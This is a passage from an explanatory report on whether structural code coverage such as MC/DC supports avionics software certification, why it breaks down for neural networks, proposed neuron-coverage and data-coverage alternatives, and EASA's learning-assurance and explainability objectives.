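where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at the point z that has a proportion p of the curve above it. The limit is about 0.8 when half the suites detect the fault and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do. For one real fault, 23 of the 6,068 available tests could detect it, and a random tenth of those tests would include at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time. Even a perfect relationship would then look moderate. This point applies less directly to the 2014 study, which measured the share of many faults detected instead of a yes or no for each one.

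Chen and colleagues then ran a different comparison on 231 real faults in Java programs. They picked existing tests at random but kept only those that increased coverage. On average, these sets were more likely to detect the fault than random sets of equal size. However, cutting a suite down to the tests needed for full coverage substantially reduced its ability to detect faults. For DO-178C, this suggests that coverage gaps are a good guide to where more tests are needed, and that a developer should not discard requirements-based tests just because coverage is complete.

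Newer results are just as mixed. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) examines tests written by language models. Across all the suites, every correlation between coverage and the detection of real bugs was below 0.5, and one measure based on modified condition coverage reached only 0.19. Correlations were moderate to strong when one model was compared with another. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) cites an analysis by Kochhar and colleagues of 100 open-source Java projects, which found no significant correlation between a project's coverage and the number of bugs reported after release. However, popular projects attract more bug reports, and developers may test their riskiest code hardest, which could hide a real benefit from coverage.

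### Tests written to satisfy the criterion

When coverage is required, developers may be tempted to let a tool generate whatever tests will satisfy it. Gay, Staats and colleagues studied the effects of this practice in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (2015). They used four cockpit display and flight guidance systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a spacecraft docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. They made 250 versions of each, adding one fault to each version.

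They used MC/DC in two ways. In one, a tool searched for inputs that would satisfy the criterion. In the other, they generated random tests and kept those that added coverage, so that MC/DC served only to select among tests that came from elsewhere. They compared each result with purely random tests of the same total length. The table gives the median percentage of faults found when the tester checks only the system's outputs, with the figure for the random tests in brackets:

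| System | Generated to satisfy MC/DC | Random tests selected using MC/DC |
|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 (93.4) | 89.7 (87.7) |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 (78.2) | 81.9 (76.6) |
| Display manager 1 | 18.6 (36.0) | 34.7 (34.3) |
| Display manager 2 | 79.8 (86.0) | 90.9 (88.1) |
| Docking | 23.3 (2.0) | 2.0 (2.0) |
| Infusion manager | 31.6 (11.3) | 6.9 (7.3) |
| Infusion alarms | 40.5 (14.6) | 15.0 (14.6) |

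On all four avionics systems, tests generated to satisfy MC/DC found fewer faults than random tests. The tool produced short tests that left most inputs at zero or false. Such a test can show that a condition changes its decision, but the effect may never reach an output the tester can see. For example, whether the wheels are turning may change a decision without affecting any output if the spoilers are disarmed. The difference mostly shrank or disappeared when the tests also checked every internal variable. Observable MC/DC, a stricter criterion that DO-178C does not require, requires the effect to reach something the tester checks. Tests generated for it found 90.5% of the faults in display manager 1, compared with 18.6% for ordinary MC/DC.

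On the docking and infusion systems, by contrast, the generated tests did much better than the random ones, because much of these systems' behavior occurs only under very specific conditions that random inputs seldom produce. Even so, the generated tests missed most of the faults.

An earlier version of the infusion manager contained seven real faults. The tool generated tests from this version to satisfy MC/DC, and only 1.8% of them failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. Several of the faults were omissions, which left no code to cover, as with the forgotten wheel condition. For instance, the pump had no way to handle requests to start and cancel an infusion at the same moment.

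The column for selected tests is closer to DO-178C, where engineers write tests from requirements and then use coverage to check them. The gains there were small and mostly limited to the avionics systems, but this use of coverage did almost no harm. Gay and colleagues think their results support measuring coverage after writing the tests. They worry that this depends on the tester's honesty, and test-generation tools keep improving. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) presents a procedure that always finds the minimum of n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, each appearing once. The procedure reached full coverage on expressions from the specification of an airborne collision avoidance system. Such a tool can save an engineer time in choosing inputs, provided the engineer still works out the right output from the requirement.

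### The argument behind the objectives

None of these experiments measured what MC/DC contributes to the safety of a certified aircraft. The case for using MC/DC depends on its role in a larger argument, most of which DO-178C leaves unstated.

In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, the argument for level D software has two main parts. The first is that the high-level requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements, and that the program that runs on the aircraft satisfies the high-level requirements. The second gives reasons for confidence in the first, namely that the developer planned the work adequately, controlled the versions of every item, had quality assurance staff check that people followed the plans, kept the authority informed, and verified the verification. Level C adds steps to the first part, because low-level requirements and a software architecture come between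 the high-level requirements and the code. Levels B and A add claims about independence.

DO-178C places structural coverage under verification of the verification. Reviews and tests are the evidence that the code meets its requirements, and coverage is a reason to trust the tests. This fits the experiments, where coverage worked best as a check on tests that already had another basis and worst when it replaced that basis. Holloway and Graydon judge that using explicit assurance cases seems feasible as an alternative to DO-178C, which matters to anyone who wants to offer different evidence for the same claim.

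Even a clear argument does not explain how reviews and tests could justify trust at the level of one failure in a billion hours. The computer scientist John Rushby has proposed an answer. On his account, this evidence bears on whether the software contains any faults at all, which is a different question from how often it fails. Let q be the probability that a program has no fault capable of causing a certain failure. A faultless program will run for any length of time without that failure, while a faulty one with failure rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). The overall probability of surviving t hours is then

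q + (1 − q)e^(−λt)

Only the second term shrinks as the hours add up. If q is 0.9, there is at least a 90% chance that the failure never happens, however long the fleet flies. That is about as good as the official target, which also leaves roughly a one in ten chance of failure over the life of a large fleet. Failure-free service then provides further evidence, because a program that fails often would probably have failed early.

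The weak point is q, the probability that the program has no faults. Nobody can confirm by inspecting a finished program that it has none, and nobody has measured how much MC/DC, or any other objective, raises q. A long record of success with the same methods would help, but a program can have faults that haven't caused a failure yet. Experienced engineers and cautious designs may also account for much of that record. Rushby's account shows that the method could work for the reasons its users give, but it doesn't show how much coverage contributes.

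### What a certifier can use

An authority must nevertheless decide whether to accept a particular program, and structural coverage has four practical properties that help.

The assurance level fixes which kind of coverage the developer needs, so nobody can choose an easier measure after seeing the results. A programmer can still make modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) easier to reach by splitting up complicated decisions, but the authority can see this in the code and object to it.

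The measurement is also repeatable, so another engineer who runs the same tests on the same program with the same tool should get the same result. Dupuy and Leveson found coverage measurement fast and easily repeatable with automated tools. Two of their three tools used different versions of MC/DC, one unique-cause and the other masking, but an engineer can trace a resulting disagreement to the definitions.

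Structural coverage also gives testing a stopping point. Chen and colleagues observe that nobody can know whether a given program needs 10 tests or 1,000. Coverage replaces that question with a finite list of statements, decisions and conditions. The analysis is complete when the tests have exercised every item or the developer has justified each exception. The developer and the authority can then agree on whether the work is finished, though faults may well remain.

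Finally, each coverage gap is at a particular place in the code, and the engineer must find out why it is there and resolve it. On HETE-2, the untested sensor errors led to new tests, and the old solar panel check turned out to be a fault. A routine that limited the strength of the satellite's magnetic coils proved unnecessary because another part of the software already did the same job.

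## Why does structural coverage fail on a neural network, and can it be redefined?

The HETE-2 engineers could act on a coverage gap because statements and conditions determined their software's behavior. A neural network's behavior depends mostly on its weights, which none of the DO-178C coverage criteria measure. A network small enough to check by hand shows the problem.

### One test covers the code

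Many networks consist of rectified linear units. Each unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise. A unit is on when its output is positive and off when its output is zero.

Three of these units can do the job of the spoiler routine. Let A, B and C stand for Armed, Weight_On_Wheels and Wheels_Turning again, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

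h₁ = max(0, A + B − 1)

h₂ = max(0, A + C − 1)

y = max(0, h₁ + h₂)

The spoilers rise if y is positive. Unit h₁ is on only if A and B are both true, and h₂ is on only if A and C are both true, so the network gives the output required by L-113 for all eight input combinations. The program that runs it does not mention spoilers at all:

```
for each layer
  for each unit i in the layer
    sum := bias[i]
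    for each input j of the unit
      sum := sum + weight[i, j] * input[j]
    if sum > 0 then output[i] := sum
    else output[i] := 0
```

Apart from the loops, this program has one decision, with one condition. In test TTF, the sum is 1 for h₁ and 0 for h₂, so the comparison is both true and false in a single run. Every statement runs, and every loop starts and finishes. This one test therefore gives full statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC, whereas the original routine needed four tests for MC/DC.

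If the bias of h₁ is changed from −1 to 0, the spoilers will rise in flight as soon as the pilots arm them. TTF still passes, and coverage is still 100%. Test TFF would expose the fault, as it did for `Deploy := Armed`. MC/DC required TFF or an equivalent test for the conventional code, but not for the network.

The same few lines of code could run a network with a million units. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered all of a network's code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from two helicopter makers and an avionics company, also warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can be enough to cover all the code.

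Writing out each unit separately instead of using loops would not help much. The program would then have three comparisons, and coverage would require each to come out both true and false. Tests TTT and FFF achieve this, and the faulty network passes both.

### The weights answer to no requirement

Each weight in the spoiler network has a clear purpose because a person chose it. Training could just as well produce a single unit, max(0, 2A + B + C − 2), which follows the same rule. The weight of 2 makes arming the spoilers necessary only because the bias is −2 and the other two weights are 1, so no engineer could write a low-level requirement for that 2 alone, or test it alone. Infinitely many other networks are also equivalent. For example, doubling the weights and bias of h₁ in the first network and halving its weight in y changes no output.

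A network that processes images may have millions of such weights. Dmitriev and colleagues assume that tracing them to specific functions is practically impossible, and conclude that a learned model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. Aircraft makers, suppliers, the FAA and NASA reached a similar conclusion in a joint project, reported in AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020). The weights may be impossible to analyze, so engineers may be unable to trace a network back to its requirements. Traceability and coverage analysis therefore cannot show that the network has no unintended functions.

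Dmitriev and colleagues propose treating the network's arithmetic as the low-level requirements for the inference code, which runs the frozen network. A reviewer can then check that the program multiplies and adds as specified, and a tester can compare its outputs with known results. These checks are useful because developers usually train a network on different hardware and software from those on the aircraft, and converting it can introduce small discrepancies. They show that the aircraft's computer runs the network correctly, but not that the network satisfies requirement H-40.

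If the developer loaded the weights as data instead, DO-178C would require them to verify all the behavior that results from the data. This rule applies to parameter data, such as configuration tables, which change a program's behavior without changing its code. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this verification practical for a small table but impossible for a large network.

Their own proposal is limited to level D, where DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage. Testers check the network against its high-level requirements, so the missing trace links do not matter. They become a problem again at level C, where those objectives apply.

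### Coverage criteria for the network itself

Since 2017, researchers have tried to define coverage on the network's units instead of its code. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen such criteria. The oldest is neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced with their testing tool DeepXplore. Let N be the set of units, T the set of tests, and φ(n, x) the output of unit n for input x. Then

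neuron coverage = |{n in N : φ(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

where the vertical bars mean "the number of" and t is a threshold the tester chooses, often zero. In other words, it is the share of units that at least one test turns on. In the spoiler network, TTT turns on all three units and gives 100% by itself. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that further testing still revealed misbehavior on unusual inputs after neuron coverage had reached 100%.

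DeepGauge, published in 2018, has finer criteria. The tester first runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest output of each unit. For k-multisection neuron coverage, the tester divides each unit's range into k equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach:

k-multisection coverage = (total number of sections reached) / (k × |N|)

Neuron boundary coverage looks outside the recorded range:

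boundary coverage = (units that went above their highest output + units that went below their lowest) / (2 × |N|)

A related criterion, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only units whose output exceeds their highest value in training. The rationale is that a network is more likely to make mistakes when its units behave in ways that were rare or absent during training.

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to networks in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018). A unit in one layer plays the part of a condition, and a unit in the next layer plays the part of a decision. In their sign-sign coverage, tests cover a pair of units (a, b) if they include two inputs for which:

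- a is on for one input and off for the other
- every other unit in a's layer stays on or stays off
- b is on for one input and off for the other

Coverage is the share of all such pairs that the tests cover. For the spoiler network, TTF and TFF cover the pair (h₁, y), while TFT and TFF cover (h₂, y). In the faulty network, no tests can cover (h₂, y), because whenever h₂ is on, h₁ is also on and turns y on by itself. An engineer would see this gap and could find the wrong bias. Sun and colleagues rank their criteria above neuron coverage and the DeepGauge criteria, and sign-sign coverage seems to work like MC/DC on this example.

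It doesn't catch the Maint_Mode problem, however. Suppose that the network has a fourth input D, for Maint_Mode, and that training has given D a weight of −1 in both h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = max(0, A + B − D − 1)

h₂ = max(0, A + C − D − 1)

If D is true, both units are off and the spoilers stay down. This behavior is not in the requirements, but the tests TTFF, TFTF and TFFF achieve full sign-sign coverage without exercising it, because D is false in all three. In the conventional routine, MC/DC revealed the extra condition because that condition was a separate item in the source code. Here the unintended function uses the same units as the intended one. A tester could treat the inputs as another layer and notice that D never changed. This is easy with four switches, but a camera image may contain hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and no requirement refers to any individual value.

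### How many cases a network contains

Each pattern of on and off units corresponds to one path through the inference code. The network applies the same formula of multiplications and additions to all inputs that produce the same pattern, so these patterns are the closest equivalent to the separate cases in an ordinary program. A small network of 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), and a billion tests can reach at most a billion of them.

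The real number is usually lower because many patterns are impossible. For example, if all 300 units are in one layer and the network has only five inputs, geometry limits the number of patterns to about 20 billion. More inputs or layers can raise this limit enormously.

Practical criteria therefore count single units or pairs of units and ignore most combinations. Even pairs can take a lot of computation. Sign-sign coverage compares every test with every other, so ten times as many tests take about a hundred times as much work. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, left it out of their experiments partly for this reason.

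### Does higher coverage reveal more faults?

Early evaluations were discouraging. According to Kim, Humbatova and colleagues' review in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2019 that coverage-guided testing was often less effective than adversarial methods, which search directly for small input changes that cause errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that raising neuron coverage could produce less natural inputs, and that coverage could even correlate negatively with fault detection. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) concluded that many of the criteria were not sensitive to a test set's variety or its ability to find defects.

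Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They began with 5,000 inputs that the model under test classified correctly. On BERT, these inputs alone gave neuron coverage of 100% at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9% at 0.5, so coverage was almost complete before the model had made a mistake.

They then made small changes to letters or words to produce two sets of inputs, one that made the model give wrong answers and one that did not. In one example, changing "medicine" to "medicwne" changed the model's answer, but changing "How" to "Htow" did not. If coverage responded to errors, the first set should have raised it much more than the second. On average, it raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more. For BERT and similar models, boundary coverage rose by 19.8 points with the inputs that caused errors and by 19.3 points with the harmless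 ones. Many of these differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to help a tester. When Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide the search for inputs that cause errors, they found less than 5% more of them.

The criteria were better at recognizing variety. For classification tasks, they ranked three test sets in the expected order of variety in 26 of 33 cases and ranked sets with more balanced categories higher in 30 of 33. But the first result depends on assuming that slightly altered copies of a few texts are less varied than the same number of different texts. Kim and colleagues question this assumption. On an image network, they found that altered copies of 100 well-chosen pictures kept most of the variety of the full test set, as measured by the outputs of the network's units.

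Ren and colleagues studied language models, so their figures may not apply to a network that finds runways. They also averaged each unit's output over the whole text, which could hide some differences. Still, their results agree with the earlier work on image networks.

Kim and colleagues examined a newer criterion, neural coverage, which Yuan and colleagues had proposed in 2023 to avoid arbitrary thresholds. For a layer of m units, it is

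(1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of units i and j, a measure of how much their outputs vary together. The final score is the sum over all layers. For a single unit, the formula gives the ordinary variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 score 100, but adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the score to 62.5. A developer could therefore lose coverage by testing more.

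Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times and found that the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. More than 89% of the score also came from the network's last layer. And because the score has no maximum, a developer can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Neural coverage therefore lacks the repeatable result and the stopping point that help make structural coverage useful to a certifier. Neuron coverage and the DeepGauge criteria have both, but that is little help if tests that reach 100% still miss the faults.

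Researchers also struggle to agree on which test sets a good criterion should score higher. Yuan and colleagues assumed that pictures altered slightly, without changing the network's answers, make a weaker test set than ordinary pictures. Kim and colleagues tried both on 101 versions of an image network with deliberately added faults. The ordinary pictures detected 44 of the faulty versions, and the altered ones detected 46. The difference is tiny, but it contradicts the assumed order. Researchers still lack a comprehensive collection of real neural network faults for comparing criteria.

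### What an engineer can do with a gap

When engineers find untested conventional code, they can read it to find out why it is there. Even if a better criterion revealed that no test had activated a certain unit in a trained network, they usually couldn't tell the unit's purpose from its weights.

The engineer could search for an input that turns the unit on. If the search produces a realistic image of a runway, a person can work out the correct answer and the image becomes another test. If it produces an image no camera would record, there may be no correct answer to compare the network's output with. Either way, the engineer still doesn't know what the unit is for, and so can't write a requirement for it.

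Pruning deletes the weights and units that contribute least to a network's outputs. AVSI compares it to removing dead code and reports that developers often prune more than 90% of a network with minimal effect on performance. The comparison seems too favorable to pruning, because removing dead code doesn't take away any behavior. A unit that contributes little on the available data may still matter for a rare input, such as a runway half covered in snow, and average performance would hardly show the loss. Pruning may also leave an unintended function in place, because the units that implement it may contribute a great deal to the outputs.

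Neural networks are also harder to repair. An engineer who finds a wrong condition in a routine can change one line and repeat the affected tests, but retraining a network may change all its weights, so the old coverage results no longer apply.

Full coverage can also mislead because it may only reflect biases that the test set shares with the training set. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage means the tests have exercised many of the features the network learned in training. If every runway in both sets has trees beside it, a network that relies on the trees could have high coverage and pass every test.

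### Covering the operating conditions with data

The main alternative is to measure how well the data cover the situations the network is meant to handle, which engineers describe in an operational design domain. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where the domain includes such things as geography, road type, speed and weather. In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) define a learned component's domain as the description of the inputs for which engineers design its behavior, as captured in its requirements. They list coverage of the requirements by the data among the evidence a developer should provide, and the FAA has described a similar property called data completeness.

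Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's position from images of a runway. Engineers might describe its domain with seven parameters: distance, sideways offset, descent angle, height of the sun, visibility, rainfall and brightness of the runway surface. If they divide each parameter into ten ranges, there are ten million combinations. Collecting images for all of them may be impractical, so the engineers could instead require every combination of two parameters. There are 21 pairs of parameters with 100 combinations each, or 2,100 combinations. Each image covers one combination from every pair, so the engineers would need at least 100 images.

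Developers can interpret a gap in this kind of coverage, unlike a gap in neuron coverage. If no images combine a low sun with heavy rain, the developer can collect some or forbid using the system in those conditions. The gap may also reveal a missing requirement, such as what the system should do when rain hides the runway markings. This restores much of what made structural coverage useful on HETE-2. There is also some evidence that it finds faults. In 2023, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa developed a variant that uses a second network to extract the parameters from the images and then checks combinations of them. Kim and colleagues report that the variant's results correlate strongly with fault detection.

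However, one image in each combination is weak evidence. If a conventional program compares altitude only with 2,500 feet, a test at 3,000 feet is good evidence for 3,100 feet too, because the program runs the same code for both. But a neural network can produce quite different outputs for two nearly identical images. Supporting even a claim of at most one error in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free tests, so a developer who made that claim separately for each of the ten million combinations would need about 300 billion independent images.

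To cover rare conditions, the developer has to include more of them than the aircraft would meet in service, so the error rate measured on the test set is not the rate to expect in service. The developer needs either two test sets or a way to weight the results by how often each condition occurs. Simulators can supply rare conditions, but AVSI warns that somebody must then show that the simulators reproduce the system's behavior over the whole range.

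People also have to choose the parameters. AVSI mentions scratched lenses and sensors that degrade with age, which a list based on weather and geometry would miss. In the spoiler example, data coverage would reveal the effect of Maint_Mode only if someone had listed it as a parameter, and nobody had a reason to.

DO-178C requires checking whether the tests cover the requirements and, separately, whether they cover the code. For a learned model, data coverage can do much of the first check, and in more detail than a review of test cases. It cannot do the second because it doesn't examine the model. Two networks tested on the same images have the same data coverage, even if one of them uses the trees to locate the runway.

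## What do aviation authorities ask of a learned component, and where does explanation come in?

An authority needs evidence about the model as well as the data to detect a network that recognizes a runway by the trees near it. Partly for this reason, EASA asks developers for explanations in addition to tests. No current or proposed text in Europe or the United States allows an explanation to replace a test. The texts differ mainly in how much explanation they call for, and EASA asks for the most.

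### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* is a concept paper, published ahead of any rules, that sets out what the agency expects to require. Issue 02 came out in March 2024. The paper isn't law, but EASA can refer to it in the documents that set the conditions for a particular certification project.

EASA sorts learned systems into three AI levels by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the system informs or advises, and a person makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions itself, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. Issue 02 does not yet cover Level 3, where nobody oversees the system continuously. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, because even a system that only advises can be dangerous if a pilot follows bad advice.

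EASA's learning assurance extends development assurance to cover errors in the learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must also work on inputs that were not in its training data (generalization) and keep working when inputs vary or conditions are adverse (robustness).

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. EASA draws the development of learned components as a W. In the first half of the W, the developer sets requirements for the component, collects data, trains the model and verifies it. In the second half, the developer converts the model into the form that will run on the aircraft, verifies that version and integrates it. The second verification is necessary because conversion can change the model's behavior slightly.

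Three of the objectives, one each for data, learning and implementation, come under what EASA calls "verification of verification". DO-178C puts structural coverage in the same category. The three objectives apply again whenever a developer reuses an approved model on a new aircraft, for a new purpose or on new hardware, even where other evidence carries over.

### Data, generalization and robustness

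The developer first defines the operational design domain parameter by parameter. For a runway camera, EASA expects the domain to cover the weather and sensor properties such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. For instance, a developer might allow a low sun only in good visibility.

The developer must also state how accurate and detailed the data need to be, who labels them and how, where they came from, and how to protect them from corruption. The data must be complete and representative of the domain, and the developer must state how independent the training, validation and test sets are. EASA expects strict independence for more critical components but might accept some overlap at low criticality. Allowing overlap seems unwise even then, since a network can score well on images it has already seen without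 having learned anything general.

Traceability remains, but it now connects each version of the model to the process that produced it, rather than connecting individual weights to requirements. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the records should trace each version from the raw data through the training runs to the installed network. An engineer who finds a fault can then look for its cause in the data.

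For performance, the developer chooses metrics and measures the model against them on independent data. EASA also asks for quantified generalization bounds, which limit how much worse the model could do in service than it did in the tests. A simple bound of this kind comes from a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose a frozen network gets a fraction ê of N test images wrong, and the images are independent samples of the conditions in service. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its true error rate e satisfies

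e ≤ ê + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.012, so a network that got 1% of the test images wrong could have a true error rate as high as 2.2%. Shrinking that term to 0.001 takes about 1.5 million images. For a network that made no mistakes on the test images, the upper limit on the error rate is tighter, at about 3/N. Even an error rate of one in a thousand means 36 wrong answers an hour for a camera that takes ten images a second, so the rest of the system has to tolerate individual errors. The inequality also doesn't cover conditions that the test images leave out.

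Robustness evidence covers small changes to the input, noise and abnormal conditions. EASA admits that it does not yet have accepted methods for some of the harder objectives. It supervised MLEAP, a two-year research project by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis, to find concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the project's topics as generalization, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness, but does not list explanation.

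Because of these gaps, EASA will at first accept learned components only at assurance level C or below, and models that learn from unlabeled data only at level D or below. In conventional designs, an independent backup can let engineers assign a part a lower level than the function it serves, but EASA does not allow this reduction inside a learned component.

### Explanations for developers, certifiers and investigators

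EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results. The level of detail and the timing must suit the recipient. EASA has nine objectives (EXP-01 to EXP-09) for development explainability, which is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want to know in detail how the model works. Another ten (EXP-10 to EXP-19) cover operational explainability, which is for pilots, air traffic controllers and other end users, who need to know enough to do their jobs.

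Under EXP-01, the developer lists everyone other than end users who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles and expected expertise. Under EXP-02, the developer works out what each of them needs. At a minimum, explanations should help strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect bias that remains in the model, and show the absence of unintended behaviors. Structural coverage and traceability serve that last purpose for conventional code.

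Under EXP-03, the developer should identify and document methods that meet those needs. The methods may explain the model as a whole, single outputs, or both. EASA's examples for the whole model include pictures of the patterns that parts of an image network respond to, and inputs that activate a given part most strongly. For single outputs, they include saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affected the output. EASA calls the list illustrative and expects research to change it.

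Unlike structural coverage criteria, EASA's guidance doesn't specify how much of the model the explanations must cover or when the developer may stop. It also names no check on whether a saliency map is faithful. Two developers could therefore meet EXP-03 with very different amounts of insight into their networks. A certifier could ask for more in a particular project, but would have no standard to cite in support.

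The remaining six objectives in this group are about monitoring and recording:

| Objective | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of how confident the system is in its output |
| EXP-05 | A monitor that checks whether inputs are within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | A monitor that checks whether outputs are within the specified performance limits |
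| EXP-07 | A monitor that checks whether confidence is at the specified level |
| EXP-08 | A record of what these monitors report |
| EXP-09 | A way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behavior afterwards |

An engineer can use a confidence figure to judge how far to rely on an answer, but can learn hardly anything from it about how the network reached that answer. The recordings are more useful for explanation. EASA wants them to preserve the sequence of inputs and outputs and, on an aircraft, to be kept in crash-resistant memory for accident investigations. Because the network is frozen, an investigator with the exact inputs can run it again and examine every internal value from the moments before the accident.

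EASA also makes learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability, which it calls "impractical" without the confidence that learning assurance gives. Tests, data checks and performance measurements therefore come before explanation methods. Explanation methods support this evidence and may add insight that it lacks, since EASA acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make a complex network transparent enough.

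### Explanations for pilots and controllers

How much an end user needs to know depends on the AI level. If a system only improves something that pilots already have, such as a display of nearby traffic, EASA considers the existing rules on cockpit design sufficient. Explanations become necessary once the system advises on decisions. Suppose a cockpit assistant recommends airport B after an engine problem. The table applies EASA's objectives to this invented case:

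| Objective | What EASA asks for | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Decide what explanation each relevant output needs | The choice of airport needs reasons |
| EXP-11 | Present it clearly and unambiguously | "Runway at A too short", not "suitability 0.41" |
| EXP-12 | Make it relevant, so that the user can judge the decision | The pilots see the fuel, weather and runway lengths that the assistant compared |
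| EXP-13 | Choose a level of detail to suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the trust placed in the system | One line in an emergency, more when there is time |
| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the detail, if the system can be customized | A new first officer asks for longer explanations |
| EXP-15 | Choose when to give it | Before the crew commits to the new route |
| EXP-16 | Give more on request | A pilot asks why the assistant ruled out airport C |
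| EXP-17 | Ensure that it is valid | If fuel decided the matter, the assistant doesn't say it was the weather |
| EXP-18 | Train users to respond to the monitors | Pilots practice what to do when confidence is low |
| EXP-19 | Tell users about unsafe operating conditions in time to act | The assistant warns that the weather is outside its design domain |

Most of these objectives concern communication. To meet them, a developer would need evidence that real users notice the explanation, understand it and act on it correctly. A convincing but false explanation could pass that kind of trial. Only EXP-17 concerns whether the explanation is true. It is one sentence long, and EASA suggests no method for meeting it, although the agency writes at length about detail and timing.

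Trust also complicates the choice of how much detail an explanation should give. EASA reasons that users who trust a system may accept shorter explanations, while those with little trust may want more. But a pilot who trusts the assistant too much would then get the least information for correcting that mistake.

EASA also counts what pilots learn in training as a form of explainability, which it calls latent explainability. In flight, pilots use this knowledge to work out why the system did something. This is practical when they have no time to read an explanation, and EASA accepts that a real-time explanation may be no benefit in a time-critical situation. However, the pilot's conclusion is a guess, and it may be wrong when the network has learned something that the instructors didn't know about.

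### When nobody can open the model far enough

EASA expects some developers to be unable to meet all the objectives on explainability and learning assurance. It offers them safety risk mitigation, an extra layer of protection in the design. The developer first judges whether the evidence is sufficient (SRM-01), considering how fully it covers the two sets of objectives, any experience in service, the AI level and how critical the component is. If the evidence is insufficient, the developer must add protection that matches the remaining risk (SRM-02).

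The main protection is a runtime monitor that checks the network's output, disables the network when something is wrong and hands over to a conventional backup. For the runway camera, the monitor might compare the estimated position with satellite navigation and stop using the camera if the two differ too much. EASA also suggests letting users switch the function off if wrong outputs distract them. Safety engineers must assess the monitor and backup like any other part of the system, and may require them to be independent of the network.

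EASA lets a monitor make up for partial evidence from explanations or from learning assurance, but it offers no other substitution. No objective allows a good explanation to make up for missing tests or missing data, and a monitor does not excuse a developer from the safety assessment. An applicant could still propose an explanation as equivalent to a test, but there is no agreed measure of what an explanation achieves.

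The fallback makes sense because a monitor can catch a wrong output without anyone knowing why the network produced it. But the monitor works only if the aircraft has another source to check the output against. If satellite navigation is jammed (and the risk of jamming might be why the camera was fitted), the monitor has nothing to compare the output with.

### From concept paper to European rules

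EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the section of the EU's AI Act on requirements for high-risk systems. Under its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the work is based on Issue 02. The change is therefore largely in legal status, from a paper that helps applicants prepare to detailed specifications for regulated use. Like Issue 02, the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that teams with them, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

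Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the most significant change is a single framework for every aviation sector. The framework classifies systems by their authority and adjusts the assurance requirements to the safety impact. Explainability remains one of its elements, along with technical robustness, safety risk mitigation and human oversight. *Christmas Challenge*, an unofficial guide to the proposal from the drone-industry blog 120magl, places operational explainability under a provision on human-centered design.

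The third edition of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, followed on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it extends coverage to further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit logic and knowledge. It also adds Level 3, where the person may be in a remote location or absent. Both extensions affect explanation. People can read the rules in a symbolic system, and EASA had already noted in Issue 02 that some applicants were turning to such methods because of aviation's safety standards. At the far end of Level 3 there is no end user, so only engineers, certifiers and investigators would receive an explanation.

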